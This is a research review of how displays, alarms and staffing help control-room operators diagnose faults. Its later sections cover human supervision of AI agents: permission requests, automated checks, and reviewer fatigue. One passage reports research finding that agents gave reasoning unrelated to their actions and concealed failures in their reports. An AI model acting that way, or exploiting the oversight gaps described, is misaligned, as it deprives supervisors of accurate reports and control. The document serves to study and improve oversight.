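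The researchers also warn of over-reliance. Among the few participants they examined individually, those with the least industry experience tended to follow the AI and ignore the written procedures, while those with more experience preferred the procedures. That is worrying because beginners are the least able to spot bad advice. But the researchers had trained the system on the faults they were testing and treated its recommended settings as ideal, so following the AI was correct in this experiment. To measure over-reliance, they would have needed to make the AI wrong some of the time.

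### Would experienced operators respond differently?

Most of this evidence comes from students. In a 2012 experiment that Abbas and colleagues cite as encouraging, 32 graduate students used software that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. They made 25 per cent fewer errors and took 25 per cent less time.

Students may gain more than operators from being told which procedure to use, because an experienced operator often knows already. The Finnish crews at Halden dealt with every fault regardless of which alarm system they had. But operators may be better at using a diagnosis, because they can compare it with what they know about the plant and notice when it does not fit. Operators could therefore benefit less than students on familiar faults and more on difficult ones, but experiments on students cannot settle that.

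### Language models as operator aids

Language models could offer more flexible advice, because operators can question them in ordinary words. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a language-model assistant they built at Texas A&M University. It runs on a laboratory model of a reactor's cooling system, which has three connected piping loops and uses electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.

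When the operator types a question, the software passes it to ChatGPT along with operating instructions, current sensor data and a description of the equipment. The language model selects the analysis needed, runs it with other software tools and writes an answer, which can include safety recommendations. The system is also connected to a simulation of the loops and a neural network that forecasts their behavior.

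This demonstration shows that engineers can connect a language model to live measurements and get a readable analysis. Lim and colleagues highlight a typical error of about 1.4 degrees Celsius, but that figure describes the neural network's temperature forecasts. It does not measure whether the assistant's advice is right or helps operators diagnose faults better. A test with operators would have to compare those with and without the assistant on the same faults, as the formaldehyde experiment did with its older kind of AI.

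The laboratory loop is also far simpler than a plant. Its control system monitors a few dozen measurements, while an operator in a real upset may face hundreds of alarms. Language models have improved quickly since 2025, so a newer one might well handle that much data. The operator would still have to read its answer and decide whether to believe it while the fault spread.

### Does understanding context answer the old objection?

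Language models considerably weaken the old objection that a machine's built-in model of which data matter can only be approximate. They can draw on procedures, diagrams, maintenance records and general engineering knowledge, so nobody has to write a rule for each situation in advance.

In the blocked strainer example, a language model with access to the piping diagram could find that both failed pumps draw water through the same strainer. If there was debris in the water according to the maintenance log, the model could combine the two facts and suggest a blockage, even if nobody had written an alarm rule for strainers. An operator could also give the model their own explanation and ask what evidence contradicts it.

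Software can also infer something about operators from what they do. The statistical models in the formaldehyde experiment used data such as the number of alarms and the number of screens a participant opened, and correctly predicted in 86 to 90 per cent of cases whether that person would fail. A future system might use similar clues to offer help before a mistake. But those figures came from complete runs, and a participant who is losing control of the plant sets off more alarms, so the models may partly have been detecting failures that had already begun.

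Some of the difficulty remains even if a machine can use context as well as an expert. The panel light that misled the operators at Three Mile Island could also lead a machine to the wrong conclusion, unless the machine accounted for how the light was wired or checked other readings. The operator also has to judge the machine's conclusion, and a clear, confident but wrong diagnosis may be harder to reject than a confusing list of alarms.

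The damage from a mistaken choice depends on what happens to the data the machine did not choose. Woods and colleagues prefer highlighting some data to blocking the rest, because people need to stay aware of the other data to change their minds or recover from a mistake. The flood in the formaldehyde plant shows the drawback of highlighting, because participants could not concentrate on the right alarm while the others were still active. A compromise would be to silence the alarms that the machine classifies as minor but leave them visible, and to interrupt the operator again if one of them contradicts the diagnosis.

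### Testing the machine on faults nobody foresaw

To find out whether a language model overcomes the old objection, researchers would have to test it on faults its designers did not prepare for. People outside the design team could choose the faults after the designers had finished the system. Diagnosing some of these faults should depend on a reading that is usually unimportant, and some should lead the machine to the wrong conclusion. Experienced operators would then face the faults with and without the machine's help.

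Researchers should report familiar and unforeseen faults separately. The chance that an operator with a machine reaches the right diagnosis is:

(chance the machine is right × chance the operator is right when it is) + (chance the machine is wrong × chance the operator is right anyway)

Suppose operators working alone correctly diagnose 60 per cent of faults, whether familiar or unforeseen. When they use the machine, they usually believe it, so they are right 95 per cent of the time when it is right but only 20 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If the machine correctly diagnoses 80 per cent of familiar faults, operators using it also get 80 per cent right. If it correctly diagnoses only 40 per cent of unforeseen faults, operators using it get 50 per cent right, which is worse than they would do alone. In a test with nine familiar faults for every unforeseen one, operators using the machine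 would average 77 per cent, and it would look like a clear success.

The result also depends heavily on how well operators recognise bad advice. With these numbers, the machine has to be right about 53 per cent of the time before it helps. If operators could still reach the right diagnosis in half the cases where the machine was wrong, that figure would fall to about 22 per cent. Researchers should therefore record what operators do after a wrong suggestion, including how long they take to abandon it.

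## Which displays and ways of working help people see what matters?

An operator can reject a machine's wrong diagnosis only by noticing something in the plant that does not fit it. Designers have therefore tried to arrange data so that people can see how readings relate to one another and to what should be happening. In a nuclear simulator, such displays helped operators watch for faults that no procedure covered, but made little difference once alarms had started. A less well-controlled comparison at a chemical site found much larger gains from redesigned screens.

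### Availability and observability

A reading is available if it exists somewhere in the control system, even on a screen that nobody has open. For Woods and colleagues, observability concerns the work people must do to extract meaning from available data. They judge a set of displays by whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting.

In airliner cockpits, information can be displayed and still be missed. Small labels show which mode the autopilot is in, but one pilot complained that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it", and a pilot who doesn't suspect a change has no reason to watch the labels that closely.

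Designers can help operators understand a reading by showing it beside the values that give it meaning, such as a flow beside its target. Software can summarize a stream of readings as an event, for example "standby pump running, flow only half restored". Displays can also show how far a reading is from what the operator should expect at that moment, which helps because people notice contrasts and changes more than absolute values.

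### One leak on two displays

Suppose a tank holds 10,000 litres, so that each percentage point of level is 100 litres. An operator is slowly filling it, and the screen lists these readings:

| Reading | At 10:00 | At 10:10 | Alarm limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow (litres per minute) | 500 | 500 | 300 and 700 |
| Outflow (litres per minute) | 440 | 440 | 300 and 600 |
| Level | 60% | 62% | 30% and 80% |

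Nothing is in alarm, and the level is rising, as it should when more liquid enters than leaves. But the tank is leaking. Over ten minutes it should have gained 600 litres, and it gained only 200:

unexplained loss = inflow − outflow − rate at which the stored liquid increases = 500 − 440 − 20 = 40 litres per minute

The list contains everything needed for this calculation, but the operator has to remember the earlier level, convert percentages to litres and have some reason to try.

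Now suppose the screen shows a picture of the tank, with bars for inflow and outflow on the same scale. A dashed line marks where the level should be, given the flows since 10:00. If the tank isn't leaking, the liquid stays at the line. By 10:10, the line is at 66 per cent and the liquid is at 62, and the gap is growing. An operator who glanced at the screen for some other reason could see that the tank was losing liquid.

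The picture helps even more if an automatic controller is holding the level at 60 per cent. The controller makes up for the leak by letting in 480 litres a minute while 440 flow out. The list shows the level steady and on target, which looks reassuring. The picture shows that the inflow bar is longer than the outflow bar although the level is not rising.

Neither display identifies the cause, because a faulty flow meter would produce the same gap as a hole in the tank. Small leaks also remain hard to detect. If each flow meter in the first case can be wrong by 2 per cent, their errors could add up to about 19 litres a minute, enough to hide a leak of 15 litres a minute.

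The operators at Milford Haven had no such picture to show them that liquid was building up in a vessel.

### Ecological interface design

The picture of the tank follows principles that Vicente and Rasmussen developed for complex industrial systems in *Ecological Interface Design* (1992). They called their method "ecological" partly because it considers operators together with their working environment. Designers analyse how the plant works before deciding how to draw it.

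Designers had usually chosen a set of faults and worked out what information operators would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen objected that this method cannot, by definition, prepare operators for faults outside the set. They considered such faults the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems.

Their alternative starts from the constraints that hold when a plant is working properly. Some are laws of nature, such as the conservation of mass, and others come from the plant's equipment and purpose. A fault breaks at least one constraint, and an operator can detect the break only if the display includes every quantity involved. Nobody knows beforehand which constraint will break, so the display should represent all those that bear on the plant's goals.

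To find these constraints, designers describe the plant at several levels, usually five. For the tank, the top level might be its purpose, to keep a reactor supplied. The levels below that are the flows of mass and energy, general functions such as storing and pumping, the state of each valve and pump, and the equipment's location and appearance. An operator who sees that the supply is falling short can work down through the equipment that serves it and ignore the rest.

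Drawing the constraints as shapes lets people judge by eye instead of calculating. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged an object's size either by looking or by calculating. Those who calculated were exactly right more often, but their answers varied more than ten times as widely. Those who looked were seldom exactly right but nearly always close. That suits an operator watching for a leak, who mainly needs to avoid large errors.

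Ecological interface design often puts more on the screen, unlike the remedy in the clutter account. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* that older interfaces typically contained all the necessary data but did not make relations such as mass and energy balance stand out.

### The DURESS experiments

Vicente tested the idea with DURESS, a computer simulation of a heating system with two reservoirs. One display showed only the component settings and the variables the operator was supposed to control. The other added information about higher-level functions. Participants watched for 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled the final readings and diagnosed the system's condition. They had no feedback, and nobody told them which faults to expect.

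The fuller display led to better diagnoses, mainly among people who understood the theory behind the system. Those who diagnosed well also tended to remember the functional variables, whereas memory for the physical settings had no significant link with diagnosis. In trials where the readings changed in ways that broke the laws of physics, people remembered them much less well. The added graphics therefore seem to have helped because they showed meaningful relations, not just because they were easier to remember as pictures.

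This counts against a simple version of the clutter account, since people did better with more on the screen. But the fuller display contained additional variables, so the comparison does not purely test the effect of reorganising the same data. Participants also only watched. The weaker benefit for beginners suggests that people need to understand a relation before a picture of it can help them much.

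In a later six-month experiment, people controlled the simulation themselves, including start-up, shutdown, and routine and unusual faults. According to *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, people with the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and corrected them sooner than people with a conventional piping diagram, though some gained much less than others. The benefit is therefore not limited to brief viewing, but the laboratory simulation was far smaller than a power station.

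### Ecological displays in a nuclear simulator

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) ran a more realistic test at Halden, reported in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*. Six licensed crews used a full simulator of a reactor identical to their own. The new displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern only the turbine operators.

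The researchers compared three sets of screens with identical alarm displays. The traditional set reproduced the plant's old wall panels. The advanced set kept the panels' equipment diagrams and added small trend graphs and other graphics. The ecological set followed Vicente and Rasmussen's method. Crews could resolve three of the six scenarios by following written procedures, and the other three involved failures that the procedures did not cover. Each crew faced one scenario of each type with each set of screens.

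An expert scored operators on actions that specialists had defined in advance as good performance. Operators got one score for the first five to ten minutes, before any alarm sounded, and another for the 30 to 40 minutes that followed.

The ecological displays had a marked advantage only during monitoring before the first alarm in scenarios without an adequate procedure. Differences elsewhere were negligible. This pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scores. Situation awareness also improved, but only in the scenarios that procedures did not cover.

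Better observability should produce this kind of benefit, because the operators had no alarm to direct them and did not know what to look for. The significance account also predicts that a good display will help most with unfamiliar faults.

Lau and colleagues had predicted that the ecological displays would help overall, and would help most throughout the scenarios without procedures, but neither effect was significant when they analysed both phases together. The advantage that did appear comes from only six runs with each display, so the finding needs to be replicated.

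The size of the benefit is also hard to judge because Lau and colleagues statistically adjusted the scores for how difficult operators found the work. The ecological and advanced displays both made the work feel easier than the traditional ones did, so the adjustment could have removed part of their benefit.

Lau and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advantage disappeared after the first alarm. By then, operators were spending more of their time carrying out a plan and less solving a problem. They also used the same kind of controls whichever display they had, so a display could help them find a fault without helping them close a valve faster.

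Anokhin (2017) reports that ecological displays considerably reduced mental load, reaction time and errors in experiments at nuclear plants. Those results are more favourable than the ones from Halden, where the gain was limited to one phase of one type of scenario.

### The ethylene operators' screens

The Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a research group led by the control-system maker Honeywell, reported larger gains from a different design. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006) describes the consortium's comparison, in which 21 operators at a North American ethylene site handled matching upsets on training simulators.

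Ten operators used a conventional interface, with a single window on each of eight screens. The other 11 used the ASM design, which shows the whole process and its details at the same time and keeps trend graphs of critical readings in view. It uses colour mainly for alarms and other conditions that need attention. When an operator opens one display, related displays open with it.

| Result | Conventional interface | ASM interface |
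|---|---|---|
| Average time to deal with an upset | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Upsets detected before the first alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Upsets handled successfully | 70% | 96% |

Operators with the ASM design were faster, and their times varied much less. Earlier detection probably explains part of the time saved. The trend graphs may have helped, because people are poor at judging from memory how a number has been changing.

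The researchers matched the scenarios and considered the two groups equally skilled, but they did not assign operators to interfaces at random. The groups came from different units, and each used the interface it had worked with for years. One unit may have been easier to control or have trained its operators better. Even if the screens explain the whole difference, the comparison cannot show which change helped, because the ASM design altered the layout, the graphs, the colours and the way operators moved between displays at the same time. The saving may have come from clearer relations between readings or from less time spent opening windows.

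The consortium also had an interest in the outcome. Its director was on the team that presented the comparison (Reising, Errington and colleagues, *Establishing Operator Performance Improvements and Economic Benefit For An ASM Operator Interface*). The team estimated, from records of past incidents and their costs, that the design could save the plant about $800,000 a year. That estimate depends on the comparison being reliable.

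Many of these ideas are now familiar in refining. PTQ (2025), a trade magazine, recommends "high-performance graphics" and says they let new operators identify abnormal conditions much as experienced ones do. In the first DURESS experiment, however, beginners gained less than experts, which gives some reason to doubt that claim.

### Reorganising an alarm flood

Designers can also reorganise the alarms themselves. In *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries through alarm summary display*, Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) tested two displays with 24 certified operators. One was the usual list, and the other, called an alarm tracker, showed each alarm as an icon on a timeline with a short description.

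Some operators used the tracker with a formal strategy of concentrating on one area of equipment at a time. They responded to more events than operators with the traditional list and made fewer false responses. Since both the display and the way of working differed between the groups, the tracker alone may not explain the difference in results. A clearer test would compare four groups, with each display used with and without training in the strategy.

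*Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, a Chemical Processing article by members of the same team, suggests that the strategy operators use matters a great deal. In a related trial, 45 operators from Sasol's synthetic fuel plants in South Africa faced floods averaging 110 alarms in ten minutes. They used a list, a timeline or a display that grouped alarms by equipment. With all three, operators could select one area, study the pattern of its alarms and then acknowledge them together.

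Operators who followed this strategy more closely identified more of the plant's problems. The strategy also helped more with the timeline than with the list. But more capable operators may have been more inclined to adopt it, which would explain part of the link. Selecting one area also shortens the list, so the result partly supports the clutter account. Unlike a fixed filter, selecting an area lets the operator choose what to hide and bring it back at any time.

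Despite two hours of training, many operators went back to their old habits and treated every display as one long list. Some thought they were doing better that way because they did not know about the alarms they had missed. Feedback on their performance might have corrected this impression, but the training did not include any.

Sasol then put the timeline in a control room for three months. Half the operators at one console and all those at the other chose it over the traditional list, and they asked to keep it afterwards. That is a good sign that people could work with it, but the earlier Halden crews also strongly preferred shorter alarm lists, even though those lists barely changed their performance.

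### What fixed panels preserved

Woods and colleagues consider the fixed panels of older control rooms crude but helpful. An operator can notice a lamp at the edge of vision while reading something else.

They compare losing this ability to wearing goggles that block all but a few degrees of view. An operator with a few computer screens has a similar problem, because most of the plant's data are out of sight and nothing in view may suggest where to look next. Woods and colleagues found that some users of flexible computer systems rebuilt this ability by arranging the systems so that each type of data always appeared in the same place.

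Fixed positions also make it easier to notice when an alarm clears. On a tile panel, the lamp goes dark where the operator last saw it. On a list, as Chemical Processing points out, the alarm may have moved to another page, and the operator will not notice it clearing. The timeline and the equipment display partly restore fixed positions by giving each area of the plant its own place.

Keeping an alarm in a fixed position does not make its meaning clear. The control room at Three Mile Island had fixed panels, and one of its operators later spoke of wanting to throw away the alarm panel because it gave no useful information.

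### Dividing the watch

Organisations can also divide the data among people. In what Woods and colleagues call a watch organisation, each person monitors one part of a system and reports to a supervisor, who combines the reports. Their main example is mission control for the space shuttle.

Suppose 60 alarms arrive in ten minutes. One person would need about 49 minutes to handle them at Reising and Montgomery's rate. Six specialists handling ten alarms each would need about eight minutes. If each then passed on two findings, the supervisor would hear 12 reports instead of 60 alarms.

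The specialists share the work, and a good report from one of them also includes context that a filter based on fixed priorities would lack. Someone who watches only the cooling system learns how it normally behaves and can tell the supervisor that an alarm is expected, or that a reading is odd although it has not reached its limit. During the Apollo 11 landing, Steve Bales could rely on colleagues who had studied the computer's alarms beforehand.

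When specialists divide the watch, they can miss problems that span their areas. If one person sees falling flow and another sees rising temperature, somebody has to connect the two. FirstEnergy's operators failed to connect their separate clues in 2003. Dividing the watch also doesn't make every alarm useful. After lightning struck Apollo 12, a mission controller said that the warning lights "were absolutely no help at all."

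Woods and colleagues' favourable view of mission control comes from observing it at work, not from an experiment comparing performance with and without specialists. Mission control also requires many experienced people, and Woods and colleagues warn that economic pressure was already leading organisations to invest less in expertise. A plant with two operators on a shift cannot copy this arrangement directly, but it could bring in extra staff during an upset and agree beforehand who would watch what.

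### Objections to redesigned displays

Each display has to be custom-built. One of the developers of ecological interface design emphasises in *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018) that it is a way of analysing a system, not a standard layout. A picture that suits a storage tank may be useless for a compressor. Even for one system, the right display depends on the task. Van Paassen and colleagues found that pilots avoiding terrain need to see how an aircraft will respond over the next few seconds, but that those details are irrelevant to planning a whole flight.

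The cost is easier to justify for a plant that will use the display for decades than for a small plant that changes often. New displays may also have to run alongside the old ones at first, which gives people more to look at. This happens in aviation, where instruments and training are highly standardised.

A display can also be based on the wrong model of the plant. Suppose engineers add a second outlet to the tank but forget to update the display. Whenever that outlet is open, the display will show a leak that does not exist, and operators may learn to ignore it. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that designers cannot show a constraint they do not know about, that sensors are noisy and that some important quantities are hard to measure. In 1992 they left open how well people would cope with these uncertainties.

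Experts' tendency to return to the raw readings can therefore be sensible. An operator who suspects a flow meter is wrong needs to see its reading as well as the balance calculated from it. Designers can reduce the conflict by building the larger picture from the individual items. Woods and colleagues describe a display for planning medical evacuations that showed each patient as a mark. Planners could see bottlenecks in the schedule from the marks together and still follow one patient's journey.

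People can also see patterns that mean nothing. Woods and colleagues warn that viewers tend to treat position and closeness on a screen as meaningful even when the designer did not intend them to be. In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, researchers who have worked with the approach acknowledge that it has led to usability concerns and misconceptions.

It is also uncertain how far the gains extend to faults that nobody foresaw. At Halden, the plant's procedures did not cover the difficult scenarios, but the researchers had chosen those scenarios and specialists had worked out the best responses. A display based on constraints can reveal an unlisted fault if the fault breaks a constraint that the designers included. If someone connected the wrong supply and the tank filled with the wrong chemical at the right rate, the mass balance would still hold. The operator would see the mistake only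 if the display also covered the liquid's composition.

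## What happens when the system being watched is an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It works through a task in steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. It may edit files, run commands or send messages, and somebody has to supervise it. The supervisor's job and problems resemble a control room operator's. In an experiment with more than 1,000 testers, people caught 14 per cent of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89 per cent. Displays that explain what an action would do also seem to help, though the evidence is weaker.

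### The supervisor's job

Supervisors of AI agents mostly approve or refuse actions. Many agents stop before a risky step, such as deleting a file, and ask the user to allow or reject it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most of these requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Like the message "valve X is closed", even a short command can be hard to judge without its context. For example, "python3 setup.py", which appears in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

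Weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incident reports in that study. In 80 cases users had let the agent run everything without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do.

Supervisors may also read records of an agent's actions and reasoning, often after other software has flagged them. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, imagine this task on a submarine, where the sailor who runs the combat control system also watches security alerts from nearly a thousand connected devices. A real intrusion can appear in the same list as a notice about outdated printer software. The sailor is busiest in shallow, crowded waters, where an intrusion would also do the most damage.

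Software developers seldom read such records while an agent is working. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of whom never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. The developers noticed trouble mainly from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Many had divided the work into small tasks, so they could wait and check the finished code.

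Some people now run several agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who do this, most commonly with three agents. The developers had built "makeshift control rooms" out of windows spread across their screens. Errors and requests for clarification needed immediate attention, but they were the signals the developers missed most consistently. Some went back to a window and found that the agent had been waiting for an answer.

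### How an agent differs from a plant

The supervisor's job is easier in one way, because an agent that has asked for permission usually waits, whereas a reactor keeps heating up while the operator thinks. The delay still matters, because the user wants the work done and other agents may be waiting too.

Plant designers can base displays on physical laws, such as the mass balance of a tank, but no such law determines how many files an agent should open. Whether an agent's action is harmful can also depend on what the user wants. Excess pressure damages a vessel whatever the operator prefers, but one user may ask an agent to send a file to an accountant while another may have forbidden it.

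The nearest substitute for a mass balance may be a record of where information came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. The request is wrong only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Software that tracks the file's sources can link the request to the full invoices, but it can check the request only against restrictions the user thought to state.

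Agents also change faster than plants. An operator may spend years learning how one reactor responds, while a developer can replace the model inside an agent at any time. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on a sense of what their agent usually got wrong, which an update could make outdated. Test results can also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) included a comparison with a competitor's automated check and cautioned in a footnote that a new version released the week before could change the results.

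An agent may also affect what its supervisor sees. Like a faulty sensor, it can mislead an operator, but it can also write a plausible explanation of its output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions, or concealed failures in their reports. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's explanation of its own behaviour was wrong about 10 per cent of the time but always sounded confident.

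Mitchell and colleagues fear that training could make this worse, though they have not tested it. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Designers can at least build the supervisor's display from an independent record of what the agent did, as Hossain and colleagues do. The operators at Three Mile Island needed a similar independent check on their misleading panel light.

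### Anthropic's August 2026 study

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, would use "auto mode" by default on most individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check allows the actions it classes as safe and blocks the others, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. To support the change, Anthropic reported an experiment that compared the check with human reviewers.

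A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

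The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated check blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that only the check caught 800 of them and only the testers caught six, so both caught the same 137.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding a human reviewer to the check would have raised detection only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If people and the check had made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16. The commands that the check missed were therefore probably harder for people too.

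People caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the check's performance stayed level. The drop may be due to tiredness, or to experience, since somebody who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another, much as an operator learns to expect false alarms. Anthropic does not say whether the testers who met the command late were otherwise similar to those who met it early.

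There are two reasons for caution. Anthropic sells the product and reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, so it benefits if customers trust the check. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Developers with their own files at risk might read more carefully, although people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

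The announcement also doesn't include a false-alarm rate for this experiment. A check could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything, so the share it catches doesn't show whether it is useful. At one customer, Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions had at least one blocked action. This suggests that the check does not constantly interrupt work, but some of those blocks may have been mistakes.

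Anthropic also found a difference in real use. It had a language model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

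None of these problems is likely to explain the gap between 14 and 89 per cent. The experiment is strong evidence that people who approve requests one after another miss most of the dangerous ones, even when the danger is clear, but weaker evidence about people who review two or three important decisions a day. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

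### Would fewer requests help?

The check's success is evidence for automation, as the workload account predicts. But the experiment cannot show why people missed the commands, since haste, boredom and a failure to understand what a command does would all produce the same results. If the clutter account is right, people should miss fewer of these commands when software removes the harmless requests.

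*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared having people review every action by an AI agent with having them review only some. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and left the participant to decide on the other ten, including all seven that went too far.

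People who saw all 18 requests blocked 60 per cent of the seven, and those who saw ten blocked 54 per cent. Removing nearly half the requests therefore brought no visible improvement, much as the Halden crews did no better with fewer alarms. But the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens after hours of requests.

A third group set standing rules beforehand for spending money, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the agent could always do it, could never do it or had to ask first. These participants saw an average of about 11 requests but blocked only 40 per cent of the seven actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected. Some may also have liked the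 agent's suggestions, since nearly everyone in all three groups approved a call to the airport that nobody had requested. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable.

### Same facts, better organised

Earlier research on control rooms rarely compared two displays that held the same data. Hossain and colleagues made this comparison for AI agents. They divided 80 volunteers among four displays, and each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests. The third display listed the agent's earlier actions in chronological order. The fourth contained the same facts but linked the relevant steps and showed their combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from full invoice data. It did not indicate whether the action broke the user's rules.

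| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 27 |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 32 |
| User's instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 44 |
| Same facts organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 43 |

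People made fewer dangerous approvals when they had more information, which counts against a simple version of the clutter account. They also found the work harder and took longer, so ranking the displays by a workload questionnaire alone would have put the least safe one first.

The comparison between the last two displays supports the significance account, but not decisively. After adjustment for other factors, organising the facts cut unsafe approvals by about 8 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a 20-point cut to a 4-point increase. The organised display was also faster to use, so some of the benefit may have come from saving effort.

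When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. This result does not fit the significance account well, because connecting the data should help most in those cases. Thirty decisions per display are too few to settle the matter, and a single sentence may have been too short to explain a long chain.

The experiment also assumed that the statement of consequences was correct. In a separate test without participants, the tracking software detected 89 per cent of 120 violations. A supervisor would have seen no warning on the screen for the ones it missed.

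### Why do users reject more plans than actions?

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents but only 3 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. On the significance account, users reject plans more often because a plan sets out the goal and the steps together, so they can see whether the steps fit the goal, while a request to run one command leaves most of that out.

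But the two rejection rates measure different decisions. A user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or incomplete, and rejecting it early wastes little work. Most individual commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would reject few of them. If 2 per cent of commands were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only those would reject fewer than users do now.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives some support to the second explanation. The developers stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent) or taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan shows the kinds of problem that developers most often look for.

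The same survey suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully are not always careful when approving its actions. Among those who thoroughly reviewed most of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew about security incidents were no more careful either. Those who examined the changed lines of code were more careful about approving several kinds of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

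Reviewing plans is not enough if the agent departs from them. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. A better experiment would show people the same dangerous action on its own and as a step in a plan, and compare how often they caught it in each case.

### Can more human review make an agent less safe?

Each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so asking about harmless actions can leave less for dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a mathematical model in which a program lets some actions run and sends the others to a person. The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews, called the capacity:

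reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), kept between 0.2 and 1

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, but its chance of catching a dangerous request falls to 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Sending a reviewer fewer requests helps only if the program choosing them picks out enough of the dangerous actions. Suppose an agent attempts 100 actions and ten of them, spread evenly, are dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 100 catches between five and six of the dangerous ones on average. If the program sends only the 40 riskiest-looking actions, and those include nine of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches between eight and nine. But if the 40 include only five of the dangerous ones, the reviewer can catch five at most, and sending all 100 would have been safer.

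Turan ran the model on 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to classify. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64 per cent of the actions to the reviewer and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy sent 72 per cent of the actions to the reviewer.

This is a model, not an experiment on people. Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way, and the result follows directly from that assumption. The labels for the 125 actions were one person's judgements, and many of the actions may have no agreed label. When Turan had a language model classify the actions from three points of view, it classified 45 as safe from the cautious view and 87 from the pragmatic one.

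Anthropic's experiment makes the assumed decline more plausible, although its testers were far from perfect even at the start. Lower starting reliability alone would not change which policy is safest, because a reviewer who was equally less reliable throughout would catch fewer problems under every policy, by the same proportion. The safest policy can depend on the shape of the decline, which nobody has yet measured for people reviewing agents.

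### Supervising many agents

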